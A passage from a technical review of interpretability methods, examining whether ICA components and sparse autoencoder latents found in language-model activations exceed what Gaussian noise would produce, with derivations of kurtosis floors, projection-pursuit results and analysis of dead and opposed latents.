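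These values are derived and are lower bounds on the maximum, since another direction could give a higher value. With 2,304 dimensions and a million samples, pure noise contains directions that look more heavy-tailed than a Laplace source, which has an excess kurtosis of 3. Reducing the gain from a typical sample to 0.01 would take $100\,d^2$ samples, or 59 million for $d = 768$.

Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, proved a matching result for data with non-Gaussian sources. If $n$ is below some constant times $d^2$, then with high probability the sample kurtosis differs from the true kurtosis by at least 4 in some direction. The direction with the highest sample kurtosis is then nearly at right angles to every true source, so even a perfect optimiser would not recover any of them.

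The weakness comes partly from kurtosis, which is sensitive to single large values. The textbook gives the example of 1,000 values with variance one, where a single value of 10 makes the excess kurtosis at least $10^4/1000 - 3 = 7$. Log cosh grows only like $|y|$ for large $y$. A sample at distance $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ adds about 590,000 to the sum of fourth powers but only 27 to the sum of log cosh. Pointing the projection direction at one sample also slightly shrinks all the other samples, and the net effect is to lower the average log cosh by about 0.0002, which is between two and three standard errors. A heavy tail would also be expected to lower it. The same projection direction raises the kurtosis by 120.

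Log cosh doesn't remove spurious components, though, because a search can also add up small deviations across the whole sample. Kurtosis and log cosh behave much alike in this case. The sampling error of the kurtosis, as a function of direction, is close to a random quartic polynomial on the sphere, which physicists have studied as a model of spin glasses. Their results suggest that a search from a random start stops at a local peak about $\sqrt{3d}$ standard errors from zero. For $d = 768$ that is 48 standard errors, or an excess kurtosis of roughly 0.24 with a million samples. The estimate is rough because it treats the sampling error as Gaussian and, for log cosh, keeps only the leading term of that error.

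A search from a random start would probably find a kurtosis of 0.24, but one that starts near the right direction could reach 0.9. Neither formula replaces running the actual algorithm on surrogate data. If the algorithm extracts components one at a time, it has one fewer dimension to search for each new component, so the spurious values should decline steadily. With half the dimensions left, the estimate falls from 0.24 to 0.17.

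For an ICA run on Gaussian data, standard normal noise of the right size works as well as a carefully fitted Gaussian copy of the activations, because whitening makes the two statistically alike.

### Spikes and bumps

People who used ICA on brain recordings found these artefacts long before anyone applied it to language models. The textbook explains the extreme case, with as many samples as dimensions. The data matrix is then square, and a suitable mixing matrix can turn it into any sources. An algorithm that searches for heavy tails will return sources that are zero except at a single sample, which look like isolated spikes when plotted over time.

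A simulation in the textbook mixed three heavy-tailed signals, each 500 time points long, into 500 channels and added a little Gaussian noise. When PCA first reduced the data to three dimensions, ICA recovered all three signals. With 50 dimensions it recovered noisier versions of them, and with 400 it returned spikes.

In a variant of the experiment that matters for text, the mixtures were smoothed over time with a ten-step moving average, again keeping 50 dimensions. ICA then failed to recover the signals and returned broad bumps instead. Smoothing makes neighbouring samples nearly identical, so the data effectively contain fewer distinct samples than the total count. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, found both artefacts in artificial signals and in magnetic recordings of the brain. They consider bumps the more severe problem, since the strict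 ICA model offers no solution to them when slow fluctuations dominate the signals.

Activations of neighbouring tokens also resemble each other, while the samples of a Gaussian surrogate are independent. If every activation were repeated $k$ times, a direction aimed at one group of repeats would gain $k\,d^2/n$ in kurtosis. With $k = 10$, the 0.59 in the table becomes 5.9. Real tokens are not exact repeats, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but an ordinary surrogate can still understate how much spurious kurtosis a sample of real text would allow. Taking fewer tokens from each of many more passages helps, but shuffling the tokens doesn't, because kurtosis doesn't depend on their order.

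### Searching for structure in noise

ICA is a special case of projection pursuit, the search for low-dimensional projections of data that look interesting. *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) showed that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, even if the data are not. Random directions are therefore an easy baseline for ICA to beat, because ICA selects the least Gaussian projections it finds.

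Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, asked what the exceptions can look like when the data are pure Gaussian noise. The answer depends on the ratio $d/n$ as both numbers grow:

- If $d/n$ goes to infinity, some projection of the noise approximates any distribution one cares to name. With many more dimensions than samples, the equations $w\cdot z_i = y_i$ have solutions for whatever values $y_i$ one prescribes.
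- If $d/n$ approaches a positive constant, some distributions become impossible, but various non-Gaussian ones remain.
- If $d/n$ goes to zero, all projections look Gaussian in the limit.

*Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (Montanari and Zhou, 2022) determined how far from Gaussian a one-dimensional projection can get in the middle case.

A million activations with 768 entries give $d/n \approx 0.0008$, which seems to fall into the last case. A spurious kurtosis of 0.59 is consistent with this because Bickel and colleagues measure closeness by the cumulative distribution. One sample in a million changes that distribution by at most one millionth, however far out it lies, but it can still dominate the average fourth power, which determines the kurtosis. The sample size $n$ has to be much larger than $d$ for every projection to look Gaussian in a histogram, and much larger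 than $d^2$ for every sample kurtosis to be small.

Bickel and colleagues also found that the problem disappears, in the limit, for projections that use only a few of the original coordinates. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) instead examines restricting the search to a subspace. By the formula above, if we kept 100 principal components, the gain from aiming at a typical sample would fall from 0.59 to 0.01, but the search would miss any non-Gaussian direction outside those 100.

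### Seeds, fresh samples and convergence

The clearest test of whether a component is really non-Gaussian is to evaluate it on new data. If a direction was fitted to one Gaussian sample, its excess kurtosis on a fresh sample of a million is zero, give or take 0.005, whether it was 0.24 or 7 on the first sample. If the direction has real heavy tails, its kurtosis stays high on the new data. Fresh samples of a surrogate take almost no compute to generate, and for real activations it is enough to hold out some of the text.

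Refitting with other random seeds is a weaker test. On Gaussian data the sampling error has an enormous number of local peaks, so different starting points should lead to different components. In whitened coordinates, if two runs in 768 dimensions are unrelated, a component's best match among the 768 components of the other run has an absolute cosine of about 0.12. In the original activation space, a component's direction is $\Sigma^{1/2}w$, which leans towards the principal axes with the most variance. Two unrelated directions then have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt P$, where $P$ is the participation ratio. In a layer like the one in Qwen-2.5-7B with 99.9% of its variance along one axis, almost all the directions would be nearly parallel, and arbitrary components would seem to agree almost perfectly from seed to seed.

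Artoni (2014) used the bootstrap to judge the reliability of ICA components in EEG recordings. The bootstrap refits ICA on data points drawn with replacement from the original data, which is a stricter test than changing the seed. However, a component aimed at a single data point will often reappear, because each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original points, some of them more than once.

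The algorithm's own convergence should also suffer. FastICA repeatedly replaces $w$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[z\,g(w\cdot z)] - \mathbb{E}[g'(w\cdot z)]\,w,$$

scaled to length one, where $g$ is the derivative of the contrast function. For Gaussian $z$, an identity known as Stein's lemma makes the two terms exactly equal, so the update is zero. With a finite sample, a small random remainder is left, and scaling it to length one turns it into a full step. The first step therefore lands almost at right angles to the starting direction. Later steps may settle on a peak of the sampling error, but slowly, and the textbook warns that FastICA sometimes oscillates. Liu and Han have rules for accepting a fit as converged and for refitting difficult layers. A surrogate run needs the same rules and a record of how often it fails them, since discarding the failures would leave only the most convincing accidents.

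Poor convergence doesn't prove that data are Gaussian, because FastICA can also fail on non-Gaussian data when it has too few samples. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) tested FastICA on $d$-dimensional data that were Gaussian in all but one direction. With $d^2$ samples per step, its estimate overlapped with the non-Gaussian direction no more than a random direction would. With $d^4$ samples per step, it found the direction within a few steps. They also prove that, in this model, FastICA needs about $d^4$ samples to find the direction in a single step, which is about 350 billion samples for $d = 768$.

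Strong structure is much easier to find. Ricci and colleagues tracked the contrast on held-out patches of natural images. It stayed near its starting value with $2d$ training patches, but with $2d^2$ it clearly moved away from that value from the start, sooner than the theory for a single hidden direction suggests. If ICA finds nothing more in real activations than in the surrogate, the activations may still have weak non-Gaussian directions that the sample was too small to reveal.

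### Round but not Gaussian

ICA can fail in the same way on non-Gaussian data. Scaling each sample of an isotropic Gaussian by a random factor, as described earlier, makes the distribution heavy-tailed but keeps it the same in every direction. ICA would return 768 heavy-tailed components, and their axes would again be arbitrary.

Comon's theorem doesn't apply to this cloud because the cloud's coordinates are not independent. When one coordinate is large in magnitude, the sample vector is probably long, so the others tend to be large too. By Maxwell's theorem, the Gaussian is the only rotationally symmetric distribution with independent coordinates. ICA can identify directions only if the data are more non-Gaussian in some directions than in others.

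Variation in length also raises the finite-sample floor. The gain from aiming a direction at a sample grows with the fourth power of the sample's length, so a sample twice the typical length gives 16 times the gain, or 9.4 instead of 0.59 for $d = 768$ and a million samples. The norm-matched Gaussian described earlier reproduces this effect if the lengths are matched in whitened coordinates, but the ordinary Gaussian surrogate does not.

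The contrasts kurtosis and log cosh treat $y$ and $-y$ alike, so ICA can miss a direction that is non-Gaussian only because it is skewed. Ricci and colleagues built a case with a skewed hidden source whose excess kurtosis was zero, and FastICA did not detect it.

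## Do the directions ICA finds in real activations exceed the Gaussian floor?

Almost all the directions ICA finds in real activations appear to exceed the Gaussian floor. The best evidence comes from ICA Lens, in which Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Half of the 150 components they examined by hand have an excess kurtosis above 20. Searching Gaussian noise of the same size for high-kurtosis directions should reach roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and choosing the direction of the most extreme noise sample would give about 1 to 6. These floors were calculated, not measured by running ICA on a Gaussian copy.

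### Getting ICA to converge

For each layer, Liu and Han sampled a million activations from random positions in Pile-10k, a collection of 10,000 documents, which they first cut to at most 1,024 tokens each. They also fitted ICA to each model's token embeddings, with one data point per vocabulary entry.

FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component has stopped changing direction between steps, so a few slow or oscillating components can make a whole layer fail. On a million raw activations, only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers passed. Scaling each activation to length one, as in all the final fits, raised this to 8. A looser rule, requiring only 95% of the components to have stopped, raised it to 10. When a layer still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again.

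Convergence is weak evidence of real structure. With only 1,000 scaled activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict rule, compared with 8 when using a million. But 1,000 points in 768 dimensions are so few that even pure noise has strongly non-Gaussian projections.

### Random directions as a baseline

Liu and Han then compared the excess kurtosis of three groups of directions in every layer. The 32,768 random directions were close to Gaussian, the decoder directions of public SAEs were clearly more heavy-tailed, and the ICA components were the most heavy-tailed. This order held in all three models.

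The SAE result is interesting because the SAEs were not trained to maximise kurtosis. The comparison with ICA may understate this result, because Liu and Han projected the activations onto the directions that ICA uses to compute its scores, but for SAEs they used the decoder directions, which add to the reconstruction, rather than the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires.

The random directions can't replace an ICA run on a Gaussian surrogate, because they involve no selection. Even taking the best of the 32,768 would barely help, because in 768 whitened dimensions the closest one to any given component has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. If the sources are independent, a source's contribution to a direction's kurtosis is proportional to the fourth power of the cosine between them, so a source with a kurtosis of 298 would add just 0.15 to the kurtosis of that closest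 direction.

Activations can also have near-Gaussian random projections without being jointly Gaussian. A 768-dimensional version of the earlier four-point example has 1,536 equally likely points, one on each side of the origin along every axis. The excess kurtosis is 765 along each axis, but along a random direction it is within a few tenths of zero, and the projected points look like a normal sample.

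Diaconis and Freedman's theorem explains why. Projecting a point of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions onto a random direction gives a roughly normal number with standard deviation $r/\sqrt d$. If nearly all points have the same length, these numbers all have the same spread. If nearly all pairs of points are also close to perpendicular, the numbers are almost independent, so together they resemble a sample from one normal distribution. If the lengths vary, most projections instead resemble a mixture of normal distributions with different widths. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the theorem for a fixed number of points and dimensions. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) proves that Diaconis and Freedman's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

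Data can meet these conditions and still be very sparse. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) gives the effect as a plausible reason why Gaussian models often fit data in one to three dimensions but rarely in many. In ICA Lens, scaling gives the activations equal lengths, apart from differences caused by centring. The random projections could therefore look nearly Gaussian even if the activations had a lot of higher-order structure.

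### Kurtosis against the calculated floor

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each of three models and list the kurtosis of all 150. The values range from −1.1 to 298 across the full list, and from 23 to 298 across their four worked examples. The table leaves out the five components that come from the embeddings and compares the other 145 with the two floors from the previous section: the estimated kurtosis for a search from a random start, and the kurtosis along the direction of the longest of a million noise samples.

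| Model | Dimensions searched | Floor, random start | Floor, longest sample | Median of real components | Real components below the higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 23.5 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,152 | 0.29 | 1.9 | 17 | 3 of 47 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | about 2,000 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 20.5 | 7 of 48 |

Of the 145 components, 134 exceed the higher floor. The lower floor is probably more relevant because log cosh, the contrast Liu and Han used, does not give a higher score to directions that point at a single sample.

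The number of dimensions ICA searched is partly inferred. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries, but all 47 components are numbered below 900, so the refitting rule must have halved the number of dimensions at least once for most layers. If ICA had searched all 2,304 dimensions, the higher floor would be about 7, and 12 of the 47 components would fall below it. Qwen's components are numbered as high as 1,940.

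The embeddings need a separate floor because they provide far fewer data points. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 entries, and in Gaussian noise of that size, a direction aimed at one typical entry would have a kurtosis of about 21. A component that the annotators labelled "kick" has a kurtosis of only 13. A clear label is weaker evidence here than elsewhere, since a direction aimed at one vocabulary entry would always seem to represent a word. However, the second annotator found that the "kick" component responds to both "kick" and "kicks", which would not be expected of a chance direction.

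The components with the lowest kurtosis also tend to be the least interpretable. None of the six components with a kurtosis between 0.2 and 0.5 received a label with more than low confidence. Of the ten components at 1.2 or below, one received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the 140 above. ICA would produce this pattern if it first found the strongly non-Gaussian directions and then filled the remaining places with nearly arbitrary ones. But the annotators could see each component's kurtosis while they worked, which may have influenced their confidence.

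### Could variation in length explain it?

Scaling the activations to length one doesn't change the floor, which is the same for every covariance. It also doesn't fully remove variation in length from the real data, because whitening stretches the low-variance directions and can give two activations of length one very different lengths. In GPT-2, a single token at three times the typical whitened length would allow a kurtosis of about 48, more than twice that of the median component.

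Several observations suggest that such outliers are not the main cause. For each component, Liu and Han collected the examples whose score had the same sign as the strongest example and at least half its size. They typically found about 20 per component. A direction aimed at one noise sample would have just one such example, because the other samples would score far lower.

The kurtoses of the five audited components from one GPT-2 layer also differ too much for length variation alone to explain: they are −1.1, 19, 79, 80 and 101. Length variation alone would make the data equally heavy-tailed in every whitened direction. It could not produce the negative value, because mixing Gaussians of different widths around the same centre never gives negative kurtosis.

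The most direct evidence comes from test sentences written after the fit. One GPT-2 component appeared to respond to the word "after". In two new sentences, it scored −22.4 and −22.7 standard deviations on that word, using the standard deviation from the fitting data. When the annotator replaced "after" with "when" in one sentence and "through" in the other, the scores were −1.0 and +1.5. A direction that had only fitted noise would almost never score beyond five standard deviations on new text.

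A surrogate that keeps the whitened lengths of the real activations would show how much length variation contributes. Its tokens would still be independent, but the real tokens came from only 10,000 documents, about 100 from each. If all 100 activations from a document were identical, the gain from aiming a direction at them would rise from 0.59 to 59 in GPT-2.

Tokens in a real document are far from identical, but some components respond to a topic or format that lasts the whole document. One Qwen component, with a kurtosis of 17, responds to JavaScript code for translating software. For a component like this, the number of relevant documents matters more than the number of tokens. Liu and Han measured kurtosis on the same collection they used for fitting, so we can't tell from their values whether such components would be equally heavy-tailed on other documents.

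### Rare words have heavy tails

Much of the kurtosis has a simple source in the text itself. Suppose that a direction takes one value on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is zero on the rest. Its excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6.$$

For a word that makes up one token in a thousand, $\kappa$ is about 995. If the word accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance along the direction, and the rest is independent Gaussian noise, the kurtosis falls to $\rho^2\kappa$. The "after" component's kurtosis of 298 would fit a word of that frequency with $\rho \approx 0.55$.

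This is real higher-order structure that a Gaussian surrogate would remove. But Heap and colleagues suggested that randomised networks may preserve much of it. Exceeding the Gaussian floor therefore shows that the activations aren't Gaussian. Showing that training caused this would require a separate comparison with an untrained network.

The formula also implies that a search for heavy tails can miss common properties. A property that holds for 21% of tokens gives a kurtosis of zero, and one that holds for half of them gives −2, the lowest possible value. The GPT-2 component with a kurtosis of −1.1, for which the annotators found no label, may reflect such a property, since an on-off property that holds for 29% of tokens would produce that value.

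Chance is a less likely explanation. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* proves that a search can find a direction with a kurtosis of exactly −2 in pure noise, but the proof requires at least about as many noise dimensions as samples. With a million samples in 768 dimensions, the rough estimate of the minimum kurtosis from a random start is only about −0.24.

### Kurtosis and context

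Liu and Han also measured how much text a component depends on. They took a token on which the component scored highly, removed the preceding text and restored it one token at a time, stopping at 11 tokens. The component's effective receptive field is the length of the shortest text, including the token itself, for which the component again ranked among the 15 strongest with its original sign. They averaged this length over the component's examples.

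Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. This may be partly because chance components have low kurtosis and no recognisable trigger, so a short stretch of text would seldom recover them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears among components with high-confidence labels. In Gemma and Qwen, the median kurtosis of these components is about 55 if the token alone was enough and 15 if they needed an average of four tokens or more.

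Ranking components by kurtosis would therefore favour word detectors. A Gemma component for text that refers back to one of two earlier alternatives needs 8.6 tokens on average and has a kurtosis of 9.8. But the association isn't strict. Another Gemma component, for repeated names with increasing numbers, needs 9.2 tokens and has a kurtosis of 35.

Cunningham and colleagues had already looked for a link between kurtosis and interpretability in SAE latents. They argued that many other features contribute a little to any projection, and that by the central limit theorem this interference should be roughly Gaussian. A real feature would then stand out through its heavy tail. They found only a weak correlation between kurtosis and automated interpretability scores, given as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table. Liu and Han suggest that locality explains the link, since a component triggered by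 a single word is easier to describe from a few examples.

### Labels and benchmarks

The annotators gave high-confidence labels to 127 of the 150 components and at least a tentative label to 142. Words were the most common type, with 54 components, followed by short phrases with 33. A second annotator tested the 127 labels with sentences that should or should not activate the labeled component, and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

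The annotators could describe most converged ICA components. However, they labelled no random directions, SAE latents or surrogate components under the same rules, so there is no baseline pass rate for comparison.

Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. The first trains a classifier on a small number of components or latents, for example to recognise world news. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. The second test removes the components most associated with a class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the others. ICA did better than public SAEs when a small or moderate number of components were removed, but SAEs caught up as more were removed. Liu and Han warn against relying on the second test alone, because its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

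ICA only rotates the whitened principal components, so when it keeps all dimensions, it contains the same information as PCA and differs only in how it divides that information among its components. The comparison with PCA did not include, as a control, an arbitrary rotation of the same principal components, like the one ICA would return on Gaussian data, tested on the same real activations. If that rotation performed as well as ICA, ICA's advantage over PCA would have nothing to do with non-Gaussianity.

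The ICA and SAE directions also partly overlap. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine. Among the audited GPT-2 components, these cosines ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44. With about 30,000 unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, chance would give roughly 0.15, or more if both methods tend to find directions near the same high-variance axes. A surrogate run would show how much of the overlap comes from the covariance.

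### The 2023 baseline

ICA had looked less promising in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues used it as a baseline for their SAEs. They compared automated interpretability scores for 150 features per method in the small language model Pythia-70M. ICA scored poorly in the early layers, but it did best among the alternatives to the SAE and was comparable to the SAE in layer 4.

Liu and Han attribute such weak results partly to the software, a standard FastICA program that ran on ordinary processors and wasn't adapted to language models. Cunningham and colleagues limited ICA to about 4 million activations because it converged slowly, but that limit doesn't explain the weak results. With only 512 dimensions, the gain from aiming at a typical noise sample is 0.07, compared with 0.59 for GPT-2 in ICA Lens.

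Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a detailed critique of ICA Lens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) accepts that ICA performed comparably to SAEs in ICA Lens, but leaves open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with much room for improvement. It adds that a language model's features may not be independent, and that there are probably more of them than ICA can return.

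## What dictionary does a sparse autoencoder learn from Gaussian data?

An SAE trained on a Gaussian surrogate should spread its latents over the directions in which the data vary, with more of them near high-variance directions. How arbitrary the learned dictionary is depends on whether the data are whitened. ICA always whitens its data, so on Gaussian input it can return any rotation, but most SAEs work on raw activations, where the covariance rules out most rotations. The predictions about surrogates below come from the loss function, while the measurements come from real activations, random networks and synthetic data.

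### Which rotations leave the loss unchanged

Take any SAE and an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Now turn the whole SAE about the mean $\mu$ of the data:

$$W_{\mathrm{enc}}' = W_{\mathrm{enc}}Q^\top, \qquad W_{\mathrm{dec}}' = Q\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad b_{\mathrm{pre}}' = \mu + Q(b_{\mathrm{pre}}-\mu).$$

On the turned input $x' = \mu + Q(x-\mu)$, the new SAE has exactly the latents that the old one had on $x$. Its error is $Q(x-\hat x)$, which has the same length as before. The squared error, the L1 penalty and the choice of the $k$ largest latents are therefore all unchanged. If $x'$ also has the same distribution as $x$, the two SAEs have the same expected loss. For a Gaussian this requires only that

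$$Q\,\Sigma\,Q^\top = \Sigma.$$

If the data have equal variance in every direction, every $Q$ satisfies this condition. If the variances along the principal axes are all different, $Q$ can only flip the signs of the coordinates along those axes. Continuous rotations are possible only among axes with equal variance.

ICA's rotational freedom on Gaussian data therefore does not carry over unchanged to SAEs, because an SAE's loss depends on the length of the error. In raw coordinates, that freedom consists of the maps $M = \Sigma^{1/2}Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which preserve the distribution for every $Q$ but generally change lengths. For example, if the variances are 9 and 1 and $Q$ is a quarter turn, $M$ turns an error of length 1 along the short axis into an error of length 3 along the long one.

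Sign flips can greatly change the directions in a dictionary. For example, flipping the second axis turns the direction $(a, b)$ into $(a, -b)$, which is neither the old direction nor its opposite. If a latent's direction spreads evenly over 50 principal axes, random flips typically leave a cosine of only 0.14 between its old and new directions. Only latents that lie almost along a single axis keep their direction, up to sign.

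Many rotations that are not exact symmetries also barely change the loss. For example, if two latents pointing in opposite directions reproduce the coordinate along an axis with variance 1.00, rotating them onto a neighbouring axis with variance 0.99 would make them explain 1% less variance. A layer with 768 principal axes has many axes with such similar variances, and their estimated order in a finite sample depends partly on chance.

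### A covering of directions

The expected dictionary is easiest to see when only one latent can be active at a time. For centred data and decoder directions $d_j$ of length one, the best possible explained variance is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j\, \max(0,\, d_j\cdot x)^2\right]}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

To raise it, the SAE has to place its directions so that most samples are at a small angle to at least one of them. Samples far from the mean have more weight, and in an elongated Gaussian they lie mostly near the long axes.

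In the example of four latents on a round two-dimensional Gaussian, the best directions lay along two perpendicular lines. Now let the variances be $a$ along the horizontal axis and $b$ along the vertical one, and place the two lines at an angle $\varphi$ on either side of the horizontal. The explained variance is

$$\frac{a\cos^2\varphi + b\sin^2\varphi + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{ab}\,\sin 2\varphi}{a+b}.$$

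With $a = b$ the best angle is 45 degrees, which gives the 82% derived earlier. With $a = 9$ and $b = 1$ the best angle is about 13 degrees, so all four latents lie close to the long axis and explain 94%, compared with 93% for lines along the two principal axes. The SAE's dictionary therefore depends on the covariance but differs from the principal components.

In higher dimensions, and with more latents active, the SAE has to cover the space with combinations of directions, which it can do only thinly. On a round Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with a given sample. If one latent moves a little, its neighbours can move to compensate, so we should expect a huge number of arrangements with almost the same loss. Gaussian data have no clusters or rays that would favour one of them. In the four-point example from the beginning,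 by contrast, the best four latents have to point at the four points.

### When whitening restores every rotation

Whitening the data before training may recover the full symmetry, depending on the details of the loss. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) compares SAEs trained on whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with ordinary SAEs. Whitening improved accuracy in classifying text from a single latent by about 7% and reduced explained variance by about 5%.

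In their procedure, the encoder and the sparsity penalty work in whitened coordinates. The decoder's output then passes through the inverse transformation before the error is computed, so an error of a given size in whitened coordinates adds more to the loss along an axis with high original variance. On a Gaussian surrogate, this loss would therefore still depend on direction. All rotations become equivalent only if the error is also measured in whitened coordinates.

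Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) describe whitening of that second kind in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They point out that it changes the loss, because directions that once had a thousand times more variance than others now count equally. An SAE trained this way on a Gaussian surrogate would have the same freedom as ICA.

Sarawatula and Klindt simulated data with higher-order structure by mixing two sparse sources, then measured the average absolute value of the data along every pair of trial directions. After whitening, the pairs with the lowest average, which are the sparsest, recovered the sources. For a whitened Gaussian, the average would be the same for every pair.

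A flat loss does not push the dictionary as a whole to rotate during training, so the final orientation should largely reflect the random initial weights.

### Opposed pairs

A standard latent is never negative, so it can only help reconstruct samples on one side of the mean. A Gaussian has equal weight on both sides, so to reproduce only the coordinate along a direction $d$, an SAE needs one latent along $d$ and another along $-d$. *AbsTopK* (2025) makes the same argument about meaningful axes, such as positive versus negative sentiment, and proposes latents that can take either sign.

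Not every latent on a surrogate needs an exact opposite. If two latents lie at an angle $\alpha$ on a round two-dimensional Gaussian and only one is active at a time, the explained variance is $(\pi + \alpha + \sin\alpha)/4\pi$. This is highest, at 50%, when they point in opposite directions. But three latents do best when they are 120 degrees apart, where they explain 71% and none has an opposite. In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ suitably placed directions are enough to reach every point with positive weights, while opposed pairs along every axis take $2d$. The prediction of opposed pairs is strongest for axes with so much variance that the SAE has to represent them on nearly every sample.

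Real SAEs contain such pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. For each latent $i$ they computed an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\ \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cos\!\left(d_i, d_j\right),$$

where $e$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 if another latent is nearly opposite in both. (Two near-copies would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues did not observe any.) Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the association between density and antipodality held in GPT-2 as well.

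A Gaussian axis would produce much the same pattern. If each latent in an opposed pair fires when the coordinate is more than 0.52 standard deviations from the mean on its side, each fires on 30% of samples. We would therefore expect high density and an opposed partner from covariance alone, so neither is evidence of higher-order structure.

The pairs can still be meaningful. Some of the dense latents in Gemma track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Others seem to follow the current topic, with one latent of a pair active for one topic and its partner for another. Sun and colleagues steered the model's output along 11 such pairs and asked a language model to judge which latent the new text resembled. When the judge saw examples from the same context, it answered "unclear" in 2–5% of cases, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other contexts. A Gaussian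 surrogate could reproduce the geometry of these pairs but not this result, because it has no text.

Signed latents remove the need for opposed pairs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that on synthetic data with known directions, signed latents cut the reconstruction error by 30–40% and made the learned dictionary much easier to identify. On whitened Gaussian data, signed latents would reduce the number of latents needed, but they could not make the dictionary identifiable, because the symmetry derived above holds for them too.

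### Dead latents

Theory doesn't predict that SAEs will generally have more dead latents on Gaussian data than on real activations, even though Gaussian data has less structure to find. Several causes of dead latents depend only on the mean and covariance, which the Gaussian copy shares with the real activations, and others come from the training procedure.

Simon and colleagues traced most early deaths to the mean. Before training, each latent has a random encoder direction $w$, and its input is

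$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every sample. If it is very negative, no sample can make the latent positive. For $N$ Gaussian samples, the expected share of latents that are dead for this reason is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}}, \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right),$$

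where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With 100,000 samples, $C$ is 4.26. The formula gives practically no dead latents for $\gamma = 1$, 20% for $\gamma = 5$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$. In TopK SAEs more latents die, because a latent must also beat its competitors on at least one sample. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with this kind of death and 0.89 with losing the TopK competition.

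Subtracting the mean removes this cause, but some latents can still die if a few directions hold nearly all the variance. In one layer of the genomic model Evo 1, 4 of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance. After centring, 73% of latents were dead before training began; whitening reduced this to zero. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) likewise found more dead latents for Llama-3.1-8B activations whose variance was concentrated in fewer directions. A Gaussian surrogate would have the same mean and the same concentrated variance.

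The numbers may not match exactly, however, because higher-order structure also has an effect. Heavy tails can give a latent a positive input when its input would otherwise always be negative. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest of 100,000 samples typically lay 8.0 standard deviations out along a random direction, compared with 4.3 for a Gaussian. In some heavy-tailed layers, Simon and colleagues found 5–15% fewer latents with permanently negative inputs than the formula predicts.

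Variation in length has the opposite effect. Rescaling a token's activation doesn't change which latents the autoencoder selects for that token, but across many tokens, differences in length add variance along the mean. The fitted Gaussian therefore produces some samples that point away from the mean, and these can activate latents that never fire on real tokens. Scaling every activation to a common length before fitting the surrogate should remove most of this difference. For GPT-2, this scaling raised the measured $\gamma$ by a median factor of 2.5 across layers.

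Training can also kill latents that were alive at the start, whatever the data:

- A learning rate that is too high can make latents overshoot and fall silent.
- A strong L1 penalty has a similar effect. In one SAE that started with no dead latents, the strongest penalty that Simon and colleagues tried killed about 80%.
- The Adam optimiser keeps running averages for each weight. If a latent fires after a long silence, outdated averages can cause a huge update that silences it again.

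None of this predicts how many latents will be dead after training on a surrogate. We would expect a perfectly trained TopK SAE to have none as long as the Gaussian varies in more than $k$ dimensions, because some samples are then always reconstructed imperfectly, and a dead latent could be redirected toward them to reduce the error. On the four-point data, in contrast, a fifth latent could not reduce the error any further. A dead latent on a surrogate is therefore a sign of imperfect training, while on real activations it could also mean that the SAE has more latents than it needs.

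Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) counted the latents that never fire in a dictionary without learned structure. As a control in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, they replaced the encoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with 131,072 random Gaussian directions. A single threshold for all latents kept an average of 123 active per token, close to the SAE's 128. On the sample they used to set the threshold, 11% of the random latents never fired.

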